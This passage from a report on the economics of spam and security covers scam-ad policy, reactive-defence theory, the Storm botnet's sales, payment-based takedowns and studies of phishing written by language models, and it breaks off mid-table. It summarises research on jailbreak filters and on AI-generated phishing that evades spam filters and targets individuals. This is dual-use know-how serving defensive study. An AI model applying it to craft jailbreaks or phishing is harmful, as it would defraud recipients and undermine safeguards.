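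How quickly a company acts also depends on who loses money from its mistakes. The OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) summarises internal documents from Meta, Facebook's parent company. The documents indicate that Meta's systems blocked an advertisement only when they calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and that scams and advertisements for banned goods brought in up to 10% of its annual revenue. Meta loses money when it wrongly blocks an advertiser, but almost none when it wrongly blocks a message as spam. In December 2026, the European Commission said that Meta had done too little to limit scam advertisements (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). In its preliminary findings, the Commission called for better checks on advertisers' identities (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook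 and Instagram*). Such checks would make it more expensive for scammers to replace a blocked advertising account.

### Reacting to attacks and planning ahead

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) mathematically tests the common advice to security managers that they should find and fix weaknesses in advance, because a defender who waits for attacks will always be a step behind. It compares a defender who learns only from past attacks with one who knows the whole system from the start but must choose one defence and keep it.

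Their model is an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker can take. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and has a reward for the attacker, which may be zero. Each line between two points is a step from one state to another, and an attack is a path along these lines. The defender divides a fixed budget among the lines. If d(e) is the budget on line e, and w(e) measures how hard that line is to defend, then

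cost of an attack = sum of d(e)/w(e) over the lines it uses,

return on attack = payoff / cost.

The payoff is the sum of the rewards along the path, so return on attack is a precise definition of effectiveness per unit of cost. The defender tries to lower this return until attackers find a better option.

The learning defender shifts budget towards the lines that attackers use. If attackers have used line e a total of n(e) times, its share of the budget is proportional to

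β^(−n(e)/w(e)),

where β is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller β means a stronger reaction to each attack.

Suppose a system has two separate routes, A and B, that are equally hard to defend (w = 1). An attack by route A earns the attacker 3 and one by route B earns 1, but the defender doesn't know these amounts. The defender has a budget of 4 and uses β = ½, so each attack doubles the weight of the route it used. The attacker sees the defence before each round and picks the route with the higher return.

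| Round | Budget on A | Budget on B | Route attacked | Payoff | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | A | 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 | A | 3 | 2.67 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 0.80 | B | 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | A | 3 | 2.67 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 0.80 | B | 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 1.33 | A | 3 | 2.67 | 1.13 |

Over six rounds the attacker collects 14 and spends 11.6, a return of 1.21. A defender who knew the payoffs would put 3 on A and 1 on B from the start, which would hold the return to exactly 1 on either route. A defender who split the budget equally and never changed it would allow a return of 1.5 in every round. The learning defender comes fairly close to the informed defender's result by watching which route the attacker prefers.

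A defender who always moves the whole budget to the route of the latest attack does far worse, because the attacker can use the other route every time at no cost. Even doubling is too strong a reaction in the long run, because the budget keeps overshooting and the return settles at about 1.15. Barth and colleagues therefore move β towards 1 as attacks accumulate. With two routes, β is about 0.55 after the first attack and 0.90 after a hundred.

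### What the theorem guarantees

Barth and colleagues prove that, for any ε above zero, the attacker's total return against the learning defender is eventually at most 1 + ε times what the same attacks would have earned against the best fixed defence. This holds for any sequence of attacks, even if the attacker knows the exact defence before each one. The defender doesn't need to know the rewards, or even that a route exists until someone uses it. The defender has allocated no budget to an unknown route, so its first use costs the attacker nothing, but this affects the average less as the rounds go by.

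"Eventually" can be a long time. The theorem requires at least

T = [(13/√2) × (1 + 1/ε) × W]² × ln|E|

rounds, where W is the total of w(e) for the lines leaving the starting point and |E| is the number of lines. With two routes, getting within a factor of two takes about 940 rounds, and getting within 10% takes about 28,000. A manager who moved staff once a week would need more than 500 years, whereas a program that adjusted a filter every minute would need about 20 days. These are worst-case figures, and the defender in the example did quite well after six rounds. But they are a good reason to automate the response, as Gmail did when it began updating its scores continuously.

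The remaining gap comes partly from luck. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin before each of 100 attacks to choose between two equally valuable routes. A defender can't learn to predict the tosses, but one route will typically receive about 54 of the attacks, and a fixed defence that happened to concentrate on that route would have done better than any learner. This advantage is about 8% after 100 attacks and less than 1% after 10,000.

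The theorem does not guarantee that spammers' return will be low. If even the best fixed defence leaves spam profitable, the learning defence may too. If the best fixed defence would make spam only just unprofitable, a gap of a few per cent between the two defences could leave it profitable for some spammers.

A learning defender can also do better than one who plans ahead with poor information. If ten routes are equally hard to defend and only one leads to anything valuable, a planner who doesn't know which one must spread the budget evenly, and the attacker gets ten times the return a well-informed planner would allow. Similarly, a mail provider that spent heavily in advance to stop spammers from poisoning its filter's training data would probably have wasted most of the money, since mass spammers had little reason to try that.

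### When attackers would have acted differently

The theorem compares the defender with the best fixed defence in hindsight, holding the attacks constant. For the six attacks in the table, the best fixed defence puts the entire budget on A, which would have cut the attacker's return to 0.88. But an attacker who faced that defence would have switched to B, which would have been undefended.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how badly this kind of comparison can mislead. If a defence provokes the attacker into doing the greatest possible damage in the next round, whatever the defender does then, a defender who keeps using it suffers the maximum loss every time. The alternatives look just as bad when judged on the same rounds, so the defender seems to have made no mistake. The paper proposes comparing the defender's losses with those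 the defender would have suffered by using the alternative all along, with the attacker responding to it. The difference is called policy regret.

No defender can guarantee low policy regret against every possible attacker. For example, an attacker might use the defender's first move to decide how much damage to do from then on. But if the attacker responds only to the defender's recent moves, the defender can guarantee low policy regret by keeping each defence in place for a while before judging it, so that the attacker's response to the previous one has time to fade.

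In the two-route example, the 3-to-1 split holds the attacker's return to 1 whatever the attacker does, so the theorem guarantees that the return against a defender that learns can't stay much above 1 either. But the theorem doesn't account for an attacker whom a strong fixed defence would have driven away for good. This matters for spam, where displacement is often the best result a defender can hope for.

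Later models allow for attackers' responses, but their defenders need to know more. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number, type and strength of attackers change arbitrarily from round to round, and the defender sees only the combined result. The defender's average shortfall after T rounds is still guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut it to a tenth. But the defender has to know in advance what each possible type of attacker wants, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker with entirely new aims, who might well be the source of a breakthrough. *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) describes it as well known that no such guarantee is possible without any prior knowledge of the attackers.

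### Attacks that nobody sees

Barth and colleagues assume that the defender sees every attack and the route it took. This is nearly true for spam, because recipients complain and Facebook can also learn from deleted posts and rejected friend requests. Victims give no such feedback about attacks they don't notice, such as the quiet theft of data.

*FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models this situation as a game. An attacker and a defender can each take control of a resource, such as a password or a server, at any time, but each move takes some effort. Neither knows who controls the resource until they make a move. Because the defender can't see attacks, it has to reset the password or reinstall the server on a schedule. But regular resets work poorly if the attacker can learn the schedule. If the defender resets a password on the first of every month, an attacker who steals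 it again on the second has it for the rest of the month. Resetting at random intervals removes that advantage. If resets take little enough effort, the defender can make them so often that the attacker gives up.

Attackers can also mislead a learning defender. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one guard protects two targets, A and B. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B, while the defender loses 1 in either case. A defender who knows this guards A three quarters of the time, and the attacker gains 0.75 on average. If the attacker behaves as though the targets were equally valuable, the defender learns to guard each half the time. The attacker can then attack A and gain 1.5 on average, which doubles the defender's average loss from 0.25 to 0.5.

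The defender can respond by guarding B very slightly less than A. An attacker who really valued the two equally would now attack B, so the impostor must either attack B too, for a gain of about 0.5, or stop pretending to value them equally.

This kind of deception probably matters little for spam. A spammer who avoids the most profitable method to mislead a filter loses income, and the filter still learns about the method from the thousands of competitors who keep using it. A single attacker with one valuable target has no competitors who would expose the method.

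Attacks on filters for AI models are also hard to detect. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that the company Sangfor updates after it fails. People find many of these failures because new tricks vary too much for software to detect reliably. Sangfor learns mainly through customers which harmful topics the filter doesn't cover.

### Losses the defender can survive

The theorem concerns averages over many rounds, so the defender has to survive the early ones. A mail provider can easily do this. If the first 10,000 copies of a new spam message get through, a few people may lose money, while the provider learns to block the next million. But an attacker who destroys a hospital's patient records on the first attempt has done the damage before the defender can learn from it. Barth and colleagues say that reactive defence is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks.

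*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model to produce harmful material it would normally refuse to produce. Peng and colleagues gave a filter one successful example of each of several kinds of jailbreak, used a language model to generate many similar ones, and retrained the filter on them. The jailbreaks' success rate fell by 99.6% for the same kinds and by 93.6% for variants the filter hadn't seen. However, the researchers designed those variants themselves, and real attackers could study the new filter before trying again. They also assume that the developer can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. They consider rapid response inadequate on its own when a single harmful answer could cause great damage. It suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series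 of answers and the developer can interrupt it, for example by closing the account.

### Moving the budget

Barth and colleagues also assume that the defender can move money and staff from one defence to another without loss. Böhme and Moore (2010) model a similar choice with 25 possible attacks, where the defender is unsure which would be cheapest for the attacker. Each successful attack costs $25,000, and the asset at risk is worth $1 million. With moderate uncertainty, the defender should buy 12 defences if it has to buy them all at the start, but should start with nine if it can add more later. The defender who can add more later suffers successful attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but its return on security spending is 53% instead of 31%, because it spends less on protection against attacks that never happen.

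With greater uncertainty, the defender who has only one chance should buy nothing and is attacked in every round, while the one who can wait should start with seven defences and is attacked in 16% of rounds. Waiting is less attractive when a defence needs a large investment that the defender can't recover. Böhme and Moore find that, in that case, a defender facing moderate uncertainty should buy more protection in advance.

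A spam filter comes close to the ideal, since changing the weight of a link or an IP address takes almost no effort. But mail providers can't change all their defenses so easily. For example, no adjustment to Gmail's spam filter could have replaced the login checks that Google built against hijackers.

Rare, severe attacks may violate all three conditions, because the intruder can stay hidden, the first success can be disastrous, and the protection that would have helped can take years to build. Barth and colleagues recommend learning from attacks only in the parts of an organisation that can survive losses and shift their budgets. A mail provider could therefore let its spam filter learn from each day's spam, but should protect the keys to its servers before anyone tries to steal them.

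## The Storm botnet and the business of pharmaceutical spam

How much filters must improve to make spam unprofitable depends on what spammers earn. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) took over part of the Storm botnet's traffic, counted the customers, and estimated that its spam generated about $7,000 a day. Before that, outsiders could do little more than guess. Joshua Corman of IBM was widely quoted as saying that Storm's spam generated "millions and millions of dollars every day".

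### Joining the botnet

Storm had three levels. A few master servers sent commands, infected computers called proxies passed them on, and other infected computers called workers sent the spam. Each worker received a message template, a list of addresses, and lists of words and links to fill the gaps in the template. It generated a different message for each address to get past filters, then reported which deliveries had succeeded and why the others had failed.

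Storm used an infected computer as a proxy if other machines could reach it from the Internet. Kanich and colleagues therefore infected eight machines of their own and edited the commands that passed through them. They changed the links in the spam to point to a copy of Storm's pharmacy, where visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error page when they clicked "Checkout". The researchers never took anyone's money or card details, and Storm would have sent the spam anyway. They also added test accounts to the address lists to see which messages reached an inbox, and removed those accounts from the spamming machines' reports so that Storm's operators wouldn't notice.

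### From 348 million messages to 28 sales

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Messages sent for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 1 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 4.2 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 33,000 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 12.4 million |

A conversion rate is the share of messages sent that end in a sale, an infection or a stolen credential. Here it was 0.0000081%. CCIED's *Spamalytics*, the project's web page, rounds this to one sale per 12.5 million messages and warns against applying it to other campaigns. Because there were so few sales, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one sale per 9 million messages to one per 19 million.

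Mail servers accepted fewer than one message in four. Some addresses were invalid, and many servers refused mail from machines on a blocklist. Of the worker bots that sent delivery reports, 81% appeared on one large blocklist during the study. Most of these were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive instructions, and half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half.

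Nobody could count how many messages reached an inbox, but test accounts give a rough idea. Gmail put about one message in 15,000 in the inbox, Yahoo one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through one in 760. If every recipient's filter had been as good as Gmail's, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of them would have needed to produce a visit to account for the recorded visits. Most visitors must therefore have had weaker filters, unless many people clicked links in their spam folders. Kanich and colleagues also found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection. Storm's pharmacy probably depended on these recipients, so its sales are weak evidence of whether its operators could beat a good filter.

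One in 376 visitors tried to buy something. Spam filters couldn't affect this last step, and a shop's owner could raise this rate without knowing anything about email.

Storm's conversion rate can be compared with one earlier figure, from a newspaper investigation that Kanich and colleagues cite. According to the investigation, a spammer named Howard Carmack advertised a herbal stimulant in ten million messages around 2003 and had a conversion rate of 0.00036. That would be 3,600 sales, and more than 4,000 times Storm's rate. If the figure should have been 0.00036%, his rate was still about 45 times Storm's. The products differed and the figure is anecdotal, but it suggests that spam became much less effective while spammers were developing botnets and automatic rewording.

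### How little a million messages earned

The 28 customers placed orders totaling $2,731.88, and all but one of them wanted "male-enhancement" products. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole network's pharmacy sales would have been $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. *Spam Not So Profitable?* (Goldman, 2009) reported the annual estimate of $3.5 million, which assumes the campaign was active every day.

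These are estimates of sales, not profits. Some customers might have abandoned the purchase or had their cards refused, while others might have ordered again later. The spammer had to share the money with the pharmacy. If the spammer kept half, as Kanich and colleagues assumed, he earned $3.93 per million messages.

Paying someone else to send a million messages cost about $80 at the time. At that price, a spammer would have spent about $28,000 on the campaign and earned less than $1,400. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves. The pharmacy campaign's address lists closely matched those of the campaigns that spread Storm, which only its owners had reason to run. Alternatively, customers who paid $80 per million may have gotten better delivery than Storm's blocklisted machines could provide.

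The owners' own costs are unknown, so the table below uses four possible costs per million messages. For each cost, it shows the profit at the measured conversion rate and the profit if better filters halved the number of sales.

| Assumed cost per million messages | Profit at the measured rate | Profit with half the sales |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.93 | $0.96 |
| $2 | $1.93 | −$0.04 |
| $4 | −$0.07 | −$2.04 |
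| $80 | −$76.07 | −$78.04 |

If each million messages cost $2 to send, a filter that let through half as much spam would turn a comfortable profit into a small loss, and sending more would add to the loss. But if most of the cost were fixed, such as programmers' pay, sending more could restore the profit. This may be why spammers so often responded to better filters by sending more.

These figures also help to test Hearn's claim that higher prices for Gmail accounts made bulk spam unprofitable. In the earlier example, the accounts needed to send a million messages cost $250 at the old price and $1,000 at the new one. To cover that cost, spam from Gmail would have had to sell about 64 times as well as Storm's at the old price and about 250 times as well at the new one. Gmail spam reached inboxes far more often than Storm's did, so the first is quite possible, but the second is harder to judge.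 Hearn's claim is plausible, but confirming it would require a conversion rate for spam sent from Gmail accounts, which nobody has published.

### Whether the profits paid for learning

Storm's owners could afford to improve their methods. Kanich and colleagues guessed that two or three good programmers developed and maintained the botnet, and half of $3.5 million a year would easily have paid them. Some of the money evidently went into development, since the workers' software could reword every message. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, recalls in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011) that the owners also watched for intruders by adding code to their sites to profile visitors. An attack of more than a gigabit per second then hit a machine at Savage's university that was following links from spam.

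Finding out which messages sold best was harder, because sales were rare. Suppose a spammer splits the mail equally between an old message and a new one that sells twice as well. For an 80% chance of a statistically clear result, the spammer needs about 68 sales in total, which takes about 560 million messages. Storm sent roughly 1.2 billion pharmacy messages on an active day, so its owners could have run this test in half a day. A spammer who sent ten million messages a day would have needed eight weeks, and the filters would have changed by then.

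High volume therefore gave the largest spammers much better feedback. Smaller spammers could instead count visits, which were 376 times as common as sales. Testing which of two messages attracted twice as many visits would take only about 1.5 million emails, though the message with more visitors may not have more buyers. Both kinds of test also took time, because although most people who clicked did so within a day, 10% of visits came between a week and a month after the email was sent.

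Storm's delivery reports were faster but less informative. A worker recorded a success whenever a mail server accepted a message. Hotmail refused most of Storm's spam, so the owners could see that it was failing. Gmail accepted much of it and then moved it to the spam folder, so workers recorded those messages as successes. The owners could have discovered this with a few test accounts, but there is no evidence of whether they did.

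Storm's other campaigns show some skill in choosing a message. The botnet spread through emails that offered a greeting card and led to malicious software. Ordinary cards infected one computer per 265,000 messages, and an April Fools' Day version infected one per 178,000. The holiday version did about 50% better, although the researchers used nearly the same website for both. But choosing a holiday theme takes little skill, and a theme that works for one day doesn't make the next campaign more effective.

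### Who knew what worked

Early spammers often ran the whole business, from sending the mail to posting the goods. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) reports that by 2010 most spammers worked as affiliates, advertisers who earned a commission of 30% to 50% on the sales they brought to someone else's shop. The company behind the shop, called an affiliate programme, supplied the website, took the payments and arranged delivery. Many affiliates rented a botnet from a third party.

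A single order could involve businesses in half a dozen countries. On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra with a link to a shop called Pharmacy Express. The shop's domain came from a Russian registrar, its name server was in China and its web host in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. Ten days later, the order arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India. Sellers were surprisingly reliable, and delivered 49 of the 56 orders that Levchenko and colleagues paid for.

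Specialisation made it easier to enter the business. An affiliate didn't need to know how to infect computers, build a shop or find a bank, and could use the best botnet, shop and banking services available. Specialisation also divided up the feedback. A botnet's operator could see which machines were getting mail accepted, but couldn't directly see sales when an affiliate was renting the botnet. The affiliate could see sales through the programme's website, which tracked the visitors who bought something. The programme saw the sales of all its affiliates and could improve the shop for all of them, but it didn't necessarily know what their messages contained.

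Affiliates were best placed to learn which wording sold, and botnet operators were best placed to learn how to get mail accepted. Both had a reason to keep this knowledge from competitors. The affiliate programme had a reason to spread the knowledge because it took a share of every sale, and it did give its affiliates advertising material. If many spammers improved at the same time, they may simply have received a better template from the same programme.

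Levchenko and colleagues traced 365 million links in three months of spam to 45 affiliate programmes, which used 69,002 domains. Far fewer organisations could therefore learn from sales on a large scale than the tens of thousands of separate shops that a filter would have counted from the domains alone.

### Why an implausible message can pay

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that the crudeness of many fraudulent emails can be profitable, even though it makes their senders seem to have learned nothing. The best-known kind promises a share of a fortune in Nigeria to anyone who helps move it abroad, then asks for fees in advance.

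The first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to days or weeks of correspondence. A person who replies, takes up the scammer's time and then becomes suspicious is a false positive for the scammer. Let d be the share of people who would pay in the end, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of corresponding with someone who doesn't pay. Corresponding with everyone is profitable only if

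d > C / (G + C).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that G is $1,900 and C is $20, so the scammer profits only if more than about 1% of those who reply pay. A believable email brings 10,000 replies, and 50 of these people pay. The scammer gains $95,000 from them but spends $199,000 on the rest, a loss of $104,000. An absurd email puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so it brings only 500 replies, but 25 of these people pay. The scammer gains $47,500 and spends $9,500, a profit of $38,000 from half as many victims.

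In a collection of such emails that Herley examined, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because nobody has compared the success rates of different stories. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* offers the simpler explanation that the first successful scammers were probably Nigerians, and that their friends and relatives copied them. A scammer in Nigeria can also supply local documents, or an accomplice who poses as an official, more easily than one who pretends to be in Romania. Beginners may even send most of the Nigerian emails and earn little, while a few people with better stories make most of the money.

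A message's crudeness is therefore poor evidence of whether a scammer has learned what works. The scammer may have found the most profitable wording, or may be copying familiar wording without knowing whether it works. Herley's argument also doesn't apply to most pharmacy spam, because a visitor who left the shop without buying cost the spammer almost nothing. Spammers who misspelled "Viagra" were trying to evade filters and had no reason to put off customers.

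Herley also explains why scammers may find it hard to learn whom to target. They need many past victims to recognise the next one, but if victims are rare, they can't find many until they know how to recognise them. Newcomers may run out of money before they learn this. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without finding a victim, and would then not know whether the method was bad or just unlucky.

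### Cutting off servers

Defenders could also attack the business behind the spam. Only a few master servers controlled Storm's many worker machines. The disconnection of McColo, the spammers' hosting company, in November 2008 tested this approach.

The drop in spam that followed didn't last. Eight months later, in July 2009, Goldman reported that spam was at record levels and made up 85% to 90% of the world's email. Spammers had evidently replaced whatever they lost, though this figure doesn't show how long it took or whether the same people were responsible.

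Spammers could easily recover from a disconnection by buying the same service elsewhere, without having to invent anything. Levchenko and colleagues reported that a server with a host that ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month. A thousand infected computers cost about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia, and domains cost less than $1 each in bulk. One Russian registrar had supplied almost 40% of the domains in the spam the researchers studied, but there were about 900 other registrars, and spammers had moved quickly when registrars acted against them before.

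### Cutting off payments

Banks were much harder to replace. An online shop that takes cards needs an account with an acquiring bank, which collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. Levchenko and colleagues bought pharmaceuticals, imitation luxury goods and software from spam-advertised shops and recorded where the money went. Three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in more than 95% of the spam for these kinds of products. Opening a new account took days or weeks, and few banks would accept such customers. During another four months of orders, several programmes changed banks, but the researchers saw only one new bank.

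Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to pay the banks behind spam. In practice, Visa and brand owners acted instead. In June 2011, Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. That November, owners of well-known brands began filing complaints. They placed test orders to identify a shop's account and reported it to the card network, which then put pressure on the bank.

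In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results using 429 successful orders from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 counterfeit software programmes. Nearly every account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened to the next orders after an account went out of use, with and without a complaint.

| | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
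|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that went out of use | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |
| Next order went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Next order went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints usually forced pharmacies to change banks but didn't make them more likely to stop taking orders. Changing banks was still expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a pharmacy's income for three to six months as security, and a programme that lost its account could also lose this money, which in many cases came to more than $1 million.

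Software sellers did worse than pharmacies. The difference in the table rests on only 16 accounts, but the sellers' own messages support it. In November 2011, one programme told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and it was closing until it found another. Soon after, someone wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign against software sellers succeeded because one large software company pursued every programme and complained again each time a new account appeared. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and pharmacies had more money to recover with.

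The sellers adapted quickly, but often lost sales as a result. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers or demanded identity documents to keep out investigators. An affiliate of one such programme complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Like Herley's scammers, these pharmacies had to avoid false positives, and a test order that led to a complaint was a very expensive one. Others replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil citrate, which gave the brand's owner less to complain about but was familiar to fewer customers. Two programmes that sold software kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell everyone else's.

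Some sellers also disguised their payments. In 2010, banks recorded close to 90% of pharmacy sales under the correct category, but by mid-2012 they recorded about 70% under false categories such as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. The disguise kept money coming in, but a bank that discovered it could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain. Programmes selling software that tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead had little success.

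McCoy and colleagues couldn't always tell whether a shop had lost its bank or had recognised them as investigators, so they may have overestimated the number of failures. They also didn't measure whether affiliates sent less spam. Later evidence is consistent with their findings. Google (2015) listed the disruption of payments to spam-advertised pharmacies and software sellers among the successes of its academic partners. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that pressure on payments could also limit services that rent out attacks on websites.

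Payment pressure worked because spammers couldn't easily replace the accounts they used to take card payments. A test order cost investigators a few tens of dollars, and the seller might need weeks to replace the account it exposed. The pressure had no effect on criminals who didn't need customers to pay by card. Spammers had already begun breaking into Gmail accounts in large numbers in 2010, before Visa changed its rules, so losing their banks can't have started the break-ins, though it may have given some spammers another reason to turn to them.

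## Spam and phishing written by language models

Spammers never had to spend much on wording. In 2008, the Storm botnet was already sending a different message to each address by filling in a template. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rewrite the whole message in fluent English or write to each recipient about their own work. This makes attacks more effective only if more messages arrive, more recipients click, or more of those who click lose money. Researchers know a fair amount about clicks but much less about losses.

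### How much spam AI writes

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of how much malicious email is written by language models. The researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email, but language models wrote almost none before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hao and colleagues used emails from before the release to calibrate three detectors, because any that a detector labelled as AI-written were almost certainly false positives. They also tested the detectors on AI-written emails that they had generated themselves.

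All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT appeared. Using the most precise one, Hao and colleagues estimated that in April 2025 AI wrote at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which an attacker impersonates a colleague or supplier in a targeted email to obtain a payment. The difference makes sense because most of the work in this fraud is finding out who approves payments, so automating a three-sentence email to a finance director saves little effort.

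The calibration assumes that people's own writing did not change after 2022. A message that a spammer drafts and then corrects with a grammar checker might now look machine-written, though this is unlikely to explain half of all spam. The estimates count messages, not senders, so a few large spammers could account for most of the 51%.

A larger problem is that Barracuda's filter had caught all of these emails. Suppose spammers send 10,000 human-written messages and 10,000 AI-written ones, and the filter misses 1% of the human-written messages and 10% of the AI-written ones. AI-written messages would make up 48% of the mail it caught but 91% of the mail it missed. If the two miss rates were swapped, the AI share of the caught mail would be 52%. A figure near 50% is therefore compatible with AI making spam either much more or much less likely to evade the filter.

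More recent counts track how phishing is delivered, not who or what wrote it. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) shows that phishing emails with QR codes rose from about one million a week in January to about six million in early April, then fell back to about one million by the end of June. The share of these attacks that used PDF files fell from 79% in April to 58% in June, while the share that used Word documents reached 40%. The pattern resembles the rise and fall of image and PDF spam in 2007, but it doesn't show whether the later attacks worked better.

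### Polished text and reworded copies

Hao and colleagues also found that the AI-written emails were more formal than the others and had fewer grammatical errors, but their requests were no more urgent (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). Hao concluded that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies (Wang, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, 2025).

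Some of the spam consisted of reworded versions of one message. Barracuda takes this as a sign that attackers were testing which wording got past filters or attracted more clicks, as marketers do in A/B tests. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that rewording defeats filters that look for many copies of the same text. The evidence of testing would be stronger if a campaign started with several versions in equal numbers, gave each its own link, and then switched to one of them.

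AI also doesn't remove the main obstacle to testing, which is that sales are rare. A model can easily write ten versions of a message instead of two, but splitting the same mailing ten ways instead of two leaves a fifth as many sales per version to compare.

Rewording can beat a filter that reads text. In a laboratory test, SpamAssassin accepted up to 73.7% of spam that a language model had rewritten, compared with at most 0.4% when a simpler program replaced words using a dictionary. The rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 per million. The owners of the Storm botnet earned about $3.93 per million messages, so they could not have afforded to rewrite each one at that price. Sending each version to 1,000 people would have cut the cost to $1.70 per million messages, but it would also have given filters 1,000 copies to learn from. Rewording also leaves the sender and the link unchanged,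 and Gmail's filter relied mainly on those.

### Personalised phishing at a German university

Language models may help phishers more by writing a separate email for each victim. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested this on all 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, as part of the university's phishing training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, USENIX Security 2026). Their program searched the web for each email address, read the first five results, summarised what it found about the person, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email, typically an invitation to a conference or a collaboration. It used small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't monitor their use.

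Czybik and colleagues report that personalising emails almost tripled the click rate. Of the 3,310 people sent a personalised email, 10.0% clicked the link. The click rates for generic emails were 3.7% for an AI-written survey invitation and 4.1% for a human-written password warning.

However, everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while about 86% of those who got a generic one had none. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

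| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information about them, the average click rate was about 10.4% for personalised emails and 5.9% for generic ones, so personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8. This figure is rough because each generic rate in the last three rows is based on about 100 emails, and the emails also differed in topic. People without public information about them may have clicked less because more of their accounts were inactive.

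Personalisation hardly helped against the third of people with the most information online. When the models had more material, they paraphrased it more loosely and used fewer specific details. A phisher targeting well-known professors or executives can't assume that more data will make a better email.

A researcher with experience in phishing also wrote 100 emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Of the 99 that arrived, 24 got a click, more than twice the rate of the AI-written emails. But the AI-written emails cost less than three cents each, or about 30 cents per click, while the researcher needed about 29 minutes per click. Even at a wage of $2.25 an hour, each click on the researcher's emails would cost more than three times as much.

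Czybik and colleagues had warned the staff to expect phishing, which probably reduced the number of clicks. But they had also set the university's spam filter to let the emails through. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails, so the exemption may have made little difference to a first attack. A second attack might be harder because the program reused a small set of sender identities, which Czybik and colleagues say a filter could have recognised once the campaign was known.

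### Automated emails that matched an expert's

The results in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) look far more alarming. The paper tested spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. Fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while the control email got 12%. Automated emails that people had checked and sometimes edited did little better, at 56%.

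The two experiments differed in almost everything that affects a click rate.

| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 7,741 university staff | 101 volunteers, recruited mainly at universities |
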